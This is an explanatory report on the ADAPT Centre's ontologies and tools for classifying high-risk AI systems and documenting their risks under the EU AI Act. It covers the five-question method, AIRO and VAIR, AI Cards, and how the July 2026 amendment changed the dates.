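# The ADAPT Centre's research on EU AI Act compliance and risk management

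## What the AI Act asks of high-risk systems, and who at ADAPT studies it

The ADAPT Centre is a publicly funded Irish research centre for artificial intelligence and digital content. Since 2021, a small group of its computer scientists has studied the European Union's AI Act, especially its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or monitors students during exams. Under the Act, a company must determine whether its system is high-risk, assess what harm it could do, and keep an up-to-date record of this work. The ADAPT group studies how much of the process software can help with.

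### The centre and the authors

ADAPT is one of the centres that Research Ireland, the state's research funding agency, supports. Its home page lists its universities as Trinity College Dublin, Dublin City University, University College Dublin and Dublin Institute of Technology, but the list is out of date because Dublin Institute of Technology merged into Technological University Dublin in 2019. Companies including Deutsche Bank and eBay also take part.

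Four researchers appear repeatedly in ADAPT's work on the AI Act. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) lists all four at ADAPT in Trinity's School of Computer Science and Statistics. An older ADAPT Centre advice page, *Interpreting the EU AI Act for Industry*, written when the Act was still a proposal, lists Harshvardhan Pandit as an assistant professor at Dublin City University, Delaram Golpayegani as a PhD student and Dave Lewis as the centre's interim director.

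Golpayegani is the lead author of ADAPT's research on the AI Act and began analysing its high-risk rules as doctoral research. Pandit has a background in data protection and is a main author of the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a set of standard terms maintained by a community group at the web standards body W3C. Lewis works on technical standards for AI and how their terms correspond to those in the law. Declan O'Sullivan has long experience with the Semantic Web, techniques for publishing data in a form that software can interpret.

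### What counts as high-risk

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It classifies AI systems mainly by what people use them for rather than how they work. Article 5 bans some practices. Companies may sell or use high-risk systems only if the systems meet detailed requirements. Article 50 imposes transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot, and these can also apply to high-risk systems. Most other systems have hardly any obligations under the Act. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Golpayegani and colleagues exclude that chapter because its risk management process differs from the one for systems.

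An AI system can qualify as high-risk by two routes. One is through Annex I, which lists existing EU product safety laws on things like toys and medical devices. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed this route. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For most purposes, the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

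The other route is Annex III, which lists uses. The law firm Arthur Cox gives its eight areas:

- biometrics
- education and training
- recruitment and the management of workers
- critical infrastructure
- essential services, both public and private
- policing and other law enforcement
- borders, migration and asylum
- the courts and democratic processes

The annex lists particular uses within each of these areas, so a system is not high-risk merely because it is used in one of them. In education, for example, the annex lists software that monitors students for forbidden behaviour during tests. Even a system with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the provider has to document why. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. ADAPT's method for deciding whether a system is high-risk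 uses five questions about the system and its use.

The Commission can amend the list in Annex III and must review it every year. It published its first review in May 2026 and concluded that it was too early to change anything, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Keeping Pace with the AI Act* (2026).

### The duties that ADAPT's work addresses

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider. Deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority, have a shorter list. ADAPT's vocabularies and templates draw mainly on these provisions:

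- Article 9, risk management. The provider must run a continuing process over the system's whole life: identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures against them. "Risk" here means how probable a harm is, combined with how severe it would be.
- Article 11 and Annex IV, technical documentation. Before the system goes on the market, the provider must write a file that demonstrates compliance and gives the authorities what they need to check it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, and the July amendment extended that option to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized business.
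- Article 13, information for deployers. The system must come with instructions that cover its purpose, its limits and its known risks.
- Articles 49 and 71, registration. Providers of Annex III systems must enter them in an EU database, most of it public. Annex VIII sets out the fields.

The same facts recur across the documents the Act requires. A system's intended purpose belongs in the technical file, the instructions and the database entry, and the risk assessment starts from it. A provider who keeps four separate documents has to correct all of them whenever the purpose changes. Golpayegani and colleagues build their case on this problem, arguing that compliance takes large volumes of information, which must be updated whenever the system, its components or its context changes.

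The group gives less attention to other requirements for high-risk systems. Articles 10 (data quality), 14 (human oversight) and 15 (accuracy and cybersecurity) are not among the key legal sources for its vocabularies, although risk records often touch on all three subjects.

### Who checks a high-risk system

A high-risk system must undergo a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market or into use. Who carries out the assessment depends mostly on how the system came to be classified as high-risk.

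For an Annex I product, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. It often involves a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards. The amended Article 43 keeps that option, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, "common specifications", that cover all of the Act's technical requirements. A system that falls under both annexes follows the product law's procedure.

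Providers of Annex III systems generally assess their own compliance. Golpayegani and colleagues invented a test case called Proctify, an exam-monitoring tool that follows a student's gaze and head position through a webcam and alerts a human instructor when something looks suspicious. Because it is used in education, it would go on the market after only its provider had assessed it. An outsider would probably examine it only later, if a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices systems already on sale) asked for the file. Oversight therefore depends heavily on the provider's own records, which is the best argument for improving their quality.

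Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems that may need assessment by a notified body. They include systems for remote identification, sorting people by bodily traits, and emotion recognition. A provider may assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise, a notified body must assess it. According to the Act's recitals, legislators limited the role of professional certifiers in the first phase because they know product safety but have little experience with other kinds of risk. The recitals give no direct reason for treating biometrics differently. The closest is a recital on remote identification, which warns that technical errors can produce discriminatory results, particularly by age, ethnicity, race, sex or disability.

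### What a harmonised standard does

Both of these exemptions from outside assessment depend on harmonised standards. The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether a published standard accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, has it cited in the EU's Official Journal. Only after this citation does a provider who follows the standard enjoy a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers. The provider must still comply with the law, but an authority that doubts the system has to show what is wrong with it.

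As of early December 2026, only one standard supporting the Act, EN 18286, appears to have taken legal effect. It sets out how a provider should run a quality management system, the subject of Article 17. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal. The risk management standard, which matters most for ADAPT's work, is further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) was still a draft in May, out for comment among the national standards bodies.

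The exemptions for product manufacturers and biometric providers both require standards that cover the Act's technical requirements (Articles 8 to 15), and a standard for Article 17 does not cover these. So if the high-risk rules applied today, neither group could use its exemption.

The gap matters for ADAPT too, because Golpayegani and colleagues had no European standards to work from. They filled in the Act's missing definitions from international standards, chiefly ISO 31073 on the vocabulary of risk management and ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology, and used others, including ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, to help interpret the Act. Their statement that no harmonised standard for the Act has come out is out of date now that EN 18286 has been published. They also call the international standards strong contenders for harmonisation, but so far that looks doubtful. For quality management,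 CEN and CENELEC wrote a new European standard even though ISO/IEC 42001 already existed, and they are drafting their own text on risk management as well. The group's definitions may still hold, but someone will have to check them against the European texts.

### The dates after the July 2026 amendment

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. The European Union moved these dates, citing delays to the standards and at many of the national authorities. The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first original deadline. The main dates are now as follows.

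| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, original list | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency duties | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

If a provider lawfully put even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. For systems meant for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The first compulsory technical files may therefore arrive more slowly than the table suggests. This also means ADAPT has had to develop and try out its methods before the law required anyone to produce the documents they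 are for.

### Why the group chose an ontology

In computing, an ontology is a formal list of concepts and the relations between them. It lets people record facts as three-part statements, such as "Proctify, has purpose, exam monitoring". If the ontology also records that exam monitoring is a kind of educational purpose, software can find Proctify when someone searches for education systems, even if nobody labelled it as one. Golpayegani and colleagues count seven published versions of the Act, from the Commission's proposal of April 2021 to the final text of July 2024, with drafts from the French and Czech presidencies of the Council and from the Parliament in between. An ontology suited a law that kept changing because, when the legislators added a high-risk use or reworded a definition, the group could change one term and leave the rest of the structure alone.

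The group reports that this mostly worked. The core model, AIRO, needed few changes between versions, mainly to definitions taken from Article 3. The detailed terms changed much more, and the group eventually moved them into a separate vocabulary, VAIR.

The July amendment has since added a legal reason to keep such records in a form that software can read. Under the revised Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a system's documentation from the market surveillance authority in a "machine-readable format". A well-kept spreadsheet might satisfy that wording, so anyone arguing for an ontology has to show what it can do that a spreadsheet can't.

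## Deciding whether an AI system is high-risk

A provider has to classify its system to find out whether the high-risk duties apply. For Annex III, that means comparing the system with a list of legal descriptions, some long and overlapping. ADAPT's researchers reduced the comparison to five questions whose answers software can check. The questions work well for finding which entry a system matches, but they can't establish whether a matching system is exempt, because that depends on how much the system influences people's decisions.

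### Five questions from 25 descriptions

Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2023), in *To Be High-Risk, or Not To Be*, presented the questions at FAccT, a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Golpayegani (2025), in *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*, a doctoral thesis, explains how the analysis worked. By the thesis's count, Annex III describes 25 categories of high-risk system in its eight areas. Golpayegani annotated each description by hand, marking the characteristics that seemed to make the system high-risk, then grouped these and looked for the smallest set that could still tell the categories apart. Five remained:

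- Domain: in which area or sector does the deployer use the system?
- Purpose: what is the end goal of using it?
- Capability: what technical ability serves that goal?
- Deployer: who uses the system under their own authority?
- AI subject: whom does the system assess or affect?

"Purpose" is narrower here than the Act's "intended purpose", which also includes the context and conditions of use. The method separates purpose from capability because one technology can serve different purposes. For example, face recognition can unlock a phone or identify a suspect in a crowd, and the annex treats these two uses differently.

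In 2023 the fourth question was about the "AI user", because drafts of the Act used "user" for what the final text calls a deployer. The authors warn in their slides that this does not mean the end user. With Proctify, the invented exam-monitoring tool, the deployer would be the university, not the instructor who watches the alerts or the student in front of the webcam. Several Annex III entries apply only when the deployer is a public authority or acts for one, so someone who read "user" as the person operating the software could miss a match.

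### Uber's identity check

One of the thesis's real cases is Uber's Real-Time ID Check, which used facial recognition to confirm that the person driving was the registered account holder. According to Golpayegani, a driver whom the system failed to recognise twice in a row would lose their contract, and their driver and vehicle licences too. Reports of unfair dismissals followed, particularly among drivers from ethnic minorities. From this description, the five answers are:

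| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Domain | Employment and the management of workers |
| Purpose | Confirming that the driver is the account holder, and ending the contract if the check fails |
| Capability | Facial recognition |
| Deployer | Uber |
| AI subject | Uber's drivers |

Golpayegani matches the system to point 4(b) of Annex III, which covers AI intended for decisions that affect the terms of work-related relationships or end work-related contracts. The wording isn't limited to employees, so arguing that its drivers are self-employed probably wouldn't help Uber.

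The Act's exception for identity checks would be a better defence, but it applies only to point 1(a), on remote biometric identification. That point excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. A system needs to match only one entry to fall under Annex III, and point 4(b) has no exception for systems that check faces. It is also doubtful that confirming identity is the "sole purpose" of a check that can lead to someone losing their contract.

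The purpose row would be the most disputed. Suppose Uber had bought the software from a company that sold it only for secure logins. The seller could reasonably say it never intended the product for employment decisions. Uber would have changed the intended purpose by linking the software to dismissal, and could then take on the provider's duties under Article 25. The five questions lead to the right entry only if the answers include what happens after a failed check.

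Some systems match more than one entry. Spanish police use VioGén to estimate how likely a victim of gender violence is to be attacked again by the same person, and they use the score to help decide who gets police protection. Golpayegani places it under point 6(a), on police assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, and possibly also under 5(a), on eligibility for essential public assistance. Either point would make it high-risk, but a classification tool should report every match because the entry affects who can see the registration. Police systems under point 6 go into a closed section of the EU database, while a system that matched only 5(a) would normally go into the public part.

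### Turning the answers into rules

Golpayegani wrote the combinations as rules in SHACL, the Shapes Constraint Language, which W3C maintains for testing whether data meets stated conditions. The rules take their terms from VAIR, the group's vocabulary. The rule for point 6(e), on profiling in criminal investigations, has five conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- The domain is law enforcement.
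- The purpose is detecting, investigating or prosecuting criminal offences.
- The capability is profiling.
- The deployer is a law enforcement authority, someone acting for one, or an EU institution, body, office or agency.
- The AI subject is a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company.

SHACL produces a detailed report only when data fails a test, so Golpayegani wrote each rule to state that the system does not meet the high-risk conditions. A system that does meet them fails the test, and the report gives the number of the clause and a summary of its text. The provider or an authority can then look up the clause and decide whether they agree.

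A spreadsheet with 25 rows and five columns could do a good part of this. The ontology's main advantage is that its rules also work with narrower terms, such as "transport police", once the vocabulary lists them as a kind of law enforcement authority. The ontology also makes it easy to keep separate sets of rules for different versions of the law and check one description against each, as Golpayegani did for the Council's 2022 text and the final Act.

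In the 2023 talk, Golpayegani and colleagues gave the example of a police system that analysed behaviour to assess suspects' past crimes. They matched it to point 6(e) of the Council's text. In the final Act, the assessment of past criminal behaviour falls under 6(d), and 6(e) covers profiling during investigations. Anyone who had recorded only "6(e)", without the version, would now be looking at the wrong clause.

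The ADAPT Centre's web form *Is My AI System High-Risk?* lets the public use the rules. The user picks a value for each of the five concepts from lists drawn from VAIR. The software turns these choices into a structured description, runs the rules on it, and returns "high-risk" or "not high-risk" with a report. The form is free, and users enter no personal information.

A system that gets a "not high-risk" result may still be high-risk under the Act. The tool covers only Annex III, so it could return this result for AI in a medical device that is high-risk under Annex I. Because a system must meet every condition in a rule, one badly chosen term in its description can also cause the tool to miss a match. Golpayegani acknowledges that the method depends on a correct description, and ADAPT offers the tool as guidance, not legal advice.

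Golpayegani also tried the five concepts on the Annex I product laws for toys and medical devices. Both laws needed a sixth concept, "modality", for the form in which the AI reaches the market, such as a finished product or a safety component. The thesis leaves open whether six concepts would be enough for the remaining product laws.

### The exemption that the questions can't settle

A system that matches Annex III may still escape the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The provider must intend it for at least one of these tasks:

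- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of something a person has already done
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment that is relevant to an Annex III use

The thesis omits the third item's condition about human review, which anyone coding the exemption would need to add. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling roughly means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour.

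AI systems influence decisions to different degrees, but none of the five questions covers how people use the output. Two recruitment tools could both go into the form as "filtering job applications", even if recruiters rarely look beyond the top ten names in one tool's ranking and the other tool only removes duplicates before a person reads every application.

Even asking about human involvement might not be enough to tell whether a system is high-risk. Police officers could raise VioGén's risk score, so a human formally made the decision, but research that Golpayegani cites found that officers mostly trusted the score despite warning signs. VioGén probably couldn't claim the exemption anyway, since scoring individuals this way looks like profiling, but other systems with a human in charge could claim it.

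This is partly because of how the Act works. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that legislators assessed risk in the abstract when they defined the categories, and left part of the concrete assessment to providers and deployers. A better vocabulary won't remove the need for that judgement. The rule against exempting systems that profile people should be easier to automate, because VAIR already lists profiling as a capability, so software could at least warn a provider that the exemption is unavailable.

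A provider who claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market or into use, and show it to the authorities if they ask. It must also register the system in the EU database. The documentation duty is in Article 6(4), which the thesis miscites as Article 5(4). The July 2026 amendment keeps both duties, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

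Golpayegani warns that misclassifying a high-risk system can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. This maximum is correct, but the Act seems to be more lenient about honest mistakes over the exemption. Under Article 80, an authority that rejects a provider's claim to the exemption first orders the provider to comply. The provider faces a fine if it misses the deadline or if it misclassified the system to get around the rules. A dated record of the provider's reasoning could therefore matter a lot. The web tool's report could supply the part about Annex III, but the provider would have to write the part about the exemption.

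### Prohibited practices need eight questions

ADAPT tells users to rule out the prohibited practices in Article 5 before they open the tool. Golpayegani has analysed these too, starting with the same five concepts and the eight bans then in the Act. The deployer's identity turned out not to matter for any of them. The other four concepts did, but telling the bans apart took four more:

- the data that the system processes
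- the locality of use, such as a publicly accessible space
- the consequence, meaning the immediate negative effect
- the impact, meaning the overall effect on individuals, groups or society

In the Act's ban on manipulative AI, the capability is the use of subliminal or deceptive techniques, the consequence is a person's impaired ability to decide, and the impact is significant harm. The ban covers both systems designed to distort behaviour and systems that only have that effect. Golpayegani records the distortion as a consequence, reasoning that hardly any provider would declare it as a purpose. This is sensible, but it makes the form much harder to fill in, because the provider has to know how the system affects people.

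The law's wording also caused problems. The Act doesn't define "subliminal", "manipulative" or "deceptive", and Golpayegani left the severity of harm out of the scheme because there was no threshold for "significant". For this ban, the eight questions are probably more useful as a guide to what a lawyer should examine than as an automatic test.

The two new bans, on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, don't fit the scheme well. A provider can fall under either ban without intending such output if its system can readily produce it and lacks adequate safeguards. None of the eight questions covers consent or safeguards, so the group would need to add both.

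### How well the evidence supports the method

The best evidence for the five questions is that they still worked as the law changed. Golpayegani repeated the analysis on five versions of Annex III, from the 2021 proposal to the final Act. Legislators rewrote many entries, but Golpayegani could still distinguish them using the same five concepts, changing only the values. The method should therefore still work when the Commission next amends the annex.

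The evidence that the questions classify real systems correctly is weaker, because the researchers who devised the scheme also judged whether it fitted. Golpayegani tested each SHACL rule on two invented systems, one that should match and one that shouldn't. Such tests can catch coding errors, but not the author's misreadings of the law.

Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs have tried the concepts outside ADAPT. *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) presents a template whose opening section describes a system's use under the five headings. The researchers interviewed two compliance experts for a first version, then revised it over several rounds with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts. To evaluate the template, they filled it in for an AI app that supports meetings, then showed this report and a more conventional one on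 the same app to eight other practitioners and five other compliance experts. Participants found the new report more complete and thought it covered the system's components and impacts more broadly. They rated both reports as highly adaptable to different uses and roles.

The result is encouraging for the template, but it provides little evidence about the five questions on their own. The conventional report described the app's use in full sentences instead of under the five headings, grouped the risks differently, and left out the benefits. Any of these differences could explain the preference. Also, no one in the evaluation was asked to classify a system. At most, the evaluation suggests that practitioners and compliance experts find the five headings a workable way to describe one.

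### The Commission's draft guidelines

The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have adopted it.

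The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. They will still affect enforcement, because Article 80 requires market surveillance authorities to use them when reviewing a claimed exemption.

ADAPT's method and the draft both make the provider responsible for the decision and start from the system's intended use. They also both recognise that a deployer who changes that use may take on the provider's role. Golpayegani and colleagues add that the decision should be reviewed whenever one of the five answers changes or the Commission amends Annex III.

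ADAPT's form and the European Commission's approach differ most over systems with many possible uses. ADAPT's form relies on one description being true. The Commission would look at everything the provider publishes, including advertising and contracts. If these present a system as broadly useful and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes it. Golpayegani proposes recording excluded uses in a machine-readable policy, which would make them easier to find and compare but presumably wouldn't give them more legal weight.

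The draft also covers topics that the five questions leave out. Its first step is to determine whether the software is an AI system, whereas ADAPT's form assumes that it is. According to *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, the draft also covers human involvement, complex or agentic systems, and the Article 6(3) exemption.

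The Commission's worked examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk could be especially useful for testing ADAPT's SHACL rules. Someone could describe each example using the five concepts, run the rules and count how often the results match the Commission's answers. The rules would probably fail on examples where the answer depends on the exemption. The remaining examples would be a much better test than invented systems, because the people who wrote the rules didn't choose the answers.

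## Recording a system's risks and producing the required documents

The provider of a high-risk system has to work out what harm the system could do and write this up for authorities and customers. ADAPT's researchers propose that the provider record the facts once, as structured data, and let software fill in the documents from it. They have shown how this works on a few example systems, but the method covers only part of the technical file the Act requires.

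### How AIRO describes a system and its risks

The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO) provides the structure for recording a system's risks. Golpayegani and colleagues describe AIRO as having 56 classes, or kinds of thing, such as "AI system" and "risk", and 61 relations that can hold between them. They took 10 of the classes and nine of the relations from existing vocabularies.

One half of AIRO describes the system and its use. It includes the five concepts from the high-risk test and others, such as the system's components and AI techniques. It also distinguishes the deployer from the "AI user", who interacts with the system, as the instructor who watches Proctify's alerts does.

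The other half describes the risks. A single relation, "has risk", connects it to the system or to one component, so a provider can attach a risk to a dataset alone. The main concepts form a chain:

- Risk source: something that can give rise to a risk, alone or in combination with other things. A related concept, vulnerability, covers the properties that make a system susceptible to a source.
- Risk: the possibility of harm itself.
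- Consequence: the direct outcome of the risk.
- Impact: what that outcome does to individuals, groups, society or the environment.
- Control: a measure that detects, reduces or removes any of the above.

ISO 31073, the international standard for risk vocabulary, defines a control as something that acts on a risk. AIRO lets a provider attach controls anywhere in the chain from a risk's source to its impact. For an AI system that monitors exams, more varied training data would address the source of errors, and an appeals process would limit their impact on students.

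### Three definitions of risk

The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. ISO 31073 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which can be good or bad, so a product that might sell better than planned also involves risk. AIRO defines risk as a "state of uncertainty associated with an AI system" that could cause harm, and describes it by its sources, consequences, impacts, likelihood and severity.

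AIRO follows the Act in counting only harms as risks, but takes much of its risk vocabulary from ISO. It treats likelihood and severity as properties of a risk, whereas the Act defines risk as the combination of the two. This should let a provider record a risk before estimating it, which is useful early in a project. However, a record could probably be valid AIRO and still lack the estimates that Article 9 requires.

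AIRO separates consequence from impact because ISO's "consequence" concerns objectives, usually an organisation's. Golpayegani and colleagues were responding to researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), who had warned that ISO's view of risk misses the Act's main concern, the effect on people's health, safety and rights. Suppose Proctify raises a false alarm and the instructor stops an innocent student's exam. The interruption may be a minor administrative problem for the university, but the impact on the student could be a failed course.

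### VAIR's longer list of terms

AIRO defines the concept of a "purpose" but doesn't list specific purposes. VAIR, the Vocabulary of AI Risks, provides these and other specific terms, 402 classes in all. The group moved them out of AIRO because a single ontology became harder to manage and reuse as it grew. Someone in another field can now take AIRO as a small core and add their own terms. Golpayegani and researchers from other universities did this for healthcare, using risks from reported incidents.

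VAIR covers uses in much more detail than harms. It lists 118 purposes but only five impacts and four consequences. More than half of its 80 risk terms are risk sources. Golpayegani explains that the legal texts and standards had little information about specific risks, and that risks depend on context. The group checked VAIR for completeness only against the categories in Annex III. Providers will therefore find it easier to describe a system's purpose than what could go wrong with it.

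### Proctify as a record

Golpayegani wrote the description of Proctify with JRC researchers who had experience of facial analysis. The software extracts gaze, head position and the position of facial landmarks from the webcam video. A model then detects suspicious behaviour, such as leaving the room. The invented provider, AIEduX, trained this model on its own dataset. When the software raises an alarm, the instructor decides what to do.

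AIEduX's risk assessment identifies several problems:

- The system may be less accurate for students with darker skin.
- Students who wear glasses may set off more false alarms.
- Both false alarms and missed cases are more common among students whose health or disability affects their facial behaviour.
- Instructors may rely too heavily on the alarms.

These problems could harm students' mental health and careers, and their rights to dignity and non-discrimination. AIEduX responds with a demographically diverse dataset, frequent accuracy tests, expert human proctors and a clear procedure for handling alarms.

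In the machine-readable version, each fact becomes a three-part statement. Here are a few of them:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Proctify | is applied within domain | Education |
| Proctify | has purpose | Detecting prohibited behaviour during test |
| Proctify | has AI subject | Student |
| Proctify | has AI user | Instructor |
| Proctify | has risk | Inaccuracy risk for darker skin |
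| Proctify | has risk control | Bias testing |

"Education", "student" and the exam purpose are VAIR terms, so any software that uses VAIR will recognise them. "Inaccuracy risk for darker skin" and "bias testing" are names made up for this record. If another provider recorded the same problem as "skin tone bias", software would need further information to match the two.

The last two rows also don't connect the testing to the skin-tone risk, because both attach directly to Proctify. AIRO has relations that link a control to the risk, consequence or impact it modifies, and some of the queries below work only if the provider uses them. Testing can only detect the problem. To reduce it, AIEduX would have to change something, such as the training data.

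### Three outputs from one record

Golpayegani built tools that use such records for the technical file, a statement of permitted uses and a registry entry. The group also published the tools and the rules for classifying systems in *Semantic Frameworks to Support Implementation of the EU AI Act*, a 2026 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*. The evidence for all of them is limited to proof-of-concept examples.

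The tool for the technical file is a set of queries in SPARQL, W3C's query language for this kind of data. Some retrieve values, such as a system's purpose and deployer, and others return yes or no. One yes-or-no query tests whether a system has a logging measure that addresses discrimination. It follows each recorded risk to its consequences and impacts, picks out impacts on the right to non-discrimination, and looks for a logging measure linked to that risk, consequence or impact.

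This would be awkward in a spreadsheet because the answer depends on several linked entries, but an ordinary database could do it. The ontology's advantage is greater when companies use the same terms, because a provider can then combine its record with its suppliers' records. As a small demonstration, Golpayegani wrote a script that finds a component's documentation on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and retrieves its licence.

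Golpayegani states that AIRO and VAIR are insufficient for a full Annex IV file, notably because they don't cover activities and processes over a system's life. For monitoring after sale, for instance, a provider needs to document both its plan and what it did.

AIUP, the AI Use Policy profile, records how a customer may use a system. It extends ODRL, a W3C language for permissions, prohibitions and duties. In the Proctify example, AIEduX permits a customer to deploy the system in education to detect forbidden behaviour during tests, with students as the AI subjects. The customer must also train its users not to rely too heavily on the alarms. AIUP can also record forbidden uses, a buyer's request or a final agreement. Buyers could use it to compare offers, and investigators could compare the agreed use with what a deployer did.

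AICat (AI Catalogue) is a vocabulary for registry entries. It extends DCAT, W3C's vocabulary for data catalogues, to cover AI systems and models. Proctify's entry includes its provider, a contact point, its market status, the country where it is available (Italy) and a link to its use policy. AICat leaves out the descriptive parts of the EU database entry, such as an explanation of the system's logic. It also marks no fields as compulsory, because there was no official guidance to follow.

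The Commission may well choose a vocabulary other than AICat for its database. Golpayegani identifies MLDCAT-AP as a possible candidate, a similar vocabulary supported by the Commission's interoperability community. It already includes risk information, which AICat currently lacks, but would need extending to describe whole AI systems.

### AI Cards

A technical file is long and contains confidential material, so a provider can't simply hand it to customers or the public. Golpayegani worked with JRC researchers on a shorter alternative, which the group presented in *AI Cards* (2024). An AI Card is a visual summary of one intended use of a system. Besides details such as its date and publisher, it has nine sections:

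| Section | Main contents |
|---|---|
| General information | Version, form of the product, AI techniques, provider and developer |
| Intended use | Domain, purpose, capability, deployer, AI subject and place of use |
| Key components | Models, datasets and other parts, with links to their documentation, and the hardware |
| Data processing | Type of processing, its legal basis and the source of the data |
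| Human involvement | The part played by users and AI subjects, and their control over outputs |
| Risk profile | Likelihood, severity and remaining risk, and the types of control in place |
| Quality | A chart of qualities such as accuracy and robustness |
| Pre-determined changes | What will change, how often and why |
| Compliance and certification | Laws, standards and codes of conduct |

The section on human involvement covers whether people know about the AI and whether they can challenge, correct or reverse its output. It also covers unintended AI subjects, people the provider never meant to involve, such as a flatmate who walks into the room during a Proctify exam.

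The machine-readable form holds the same information in AIRO and VAIR terms, and SPARQL queries can retrieve the information needed for the visual card. A provider can then update this form and produce a new card from it.

Golpayegani surveyed 50 people about the cards: 23 master's students at Dublin City University, 18 academics at ADAPT and nine people from industry, policy and standards. Eighty-six percent of respondents rated the visual form useful or very useful. On the System Usability Scale, which runs from 0 to 100, the mean score was 62.95 and the median 61.25. In the thesis, Golpayegani calls this fairly good, but it is slightly below the commonly cited average of about 68. The comparison is rough because the scale is for interactive software and Golpayegani adapted the wording to suit a static card.

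The survey measured impressions of a finished example. Golpayegani didn't test how easily people could fill in a card, since the plan was to generate cards automatically. Most of the participants also came from ADAPT or one of its universities, so providers and regulators might respond differently.

The written comments are more informative than the score. A researcher at an EU institution pointed out that the card didn't show which fundamental rights were at risk or whether the measures were effective. Another participant objected that the cards assume the provider already knows the main uses and impacts. Participants also complained that a high-level picture gives little insight into risk management, which is a process, and that developers could hide problems if nobody audited their claims. One participant warned against trying to be "all things to all people".

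Golpayegani changed several fields in response, adding the source of the data, the hardware and the system's EU database number. Requests for more detail mostly didn't change the visual card, because it was meant to be a summary. A summary makes sense for a buyer comparing products, but an assessor would still need the full file.

### Linking the Act to standards

A card can list the standards that a provider follows, but not which of the Act's requirements each standard covers. Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, presented the Trustworthy AI Requirements ontology (TAIR) to record these links. They split the provider's duties in a draft of the Act into 118 requirements, tied these to 46 terms defined in the draft, and linked them to clauses in ISO's template for management system standards. A link can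 be partial, for example if the Act uses "shall" where the standard uses only "should". Hernandez and colleagues checked TAIR only for errors in ontology design, so there is no evidence yet that its links are legally sound. Anyone using it now would have to redo the mapping for the final Act and the new European standards. Publishing the result could be difficult because many standards are behind a paywall.

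### Who has used the ontologies

Golpayegani and colleagues analysed works that had cited their original papers on AIRO and VAIR as of July 2026. They found 63 for AIRO and 58 for VAIR. Their total of 121 counts ten works twice because they cite both papers, so there are 111 separate works. The VAIR paper also introduced the five questions for classifying systems, which explains many of its citations. A work can appear in more than one row below.

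| Reason for citing | AIRO paper | VAIR paper |
|---|---|---|
| Related work | 36 | 23 |
| Background information | 9 | 21 |
| Reuse of the ontology | 22 | 8 |
| Reuse of the legal analysis | 3 | 14 |

Most of the works therefore only mention the research. Still, 22 of them reuse AIRO, which is a good sign, although "reuse" includes reading it as a list of concepts without loading it into software. These 22 works cover topics such as compliance checking, risk management and documenting bias.

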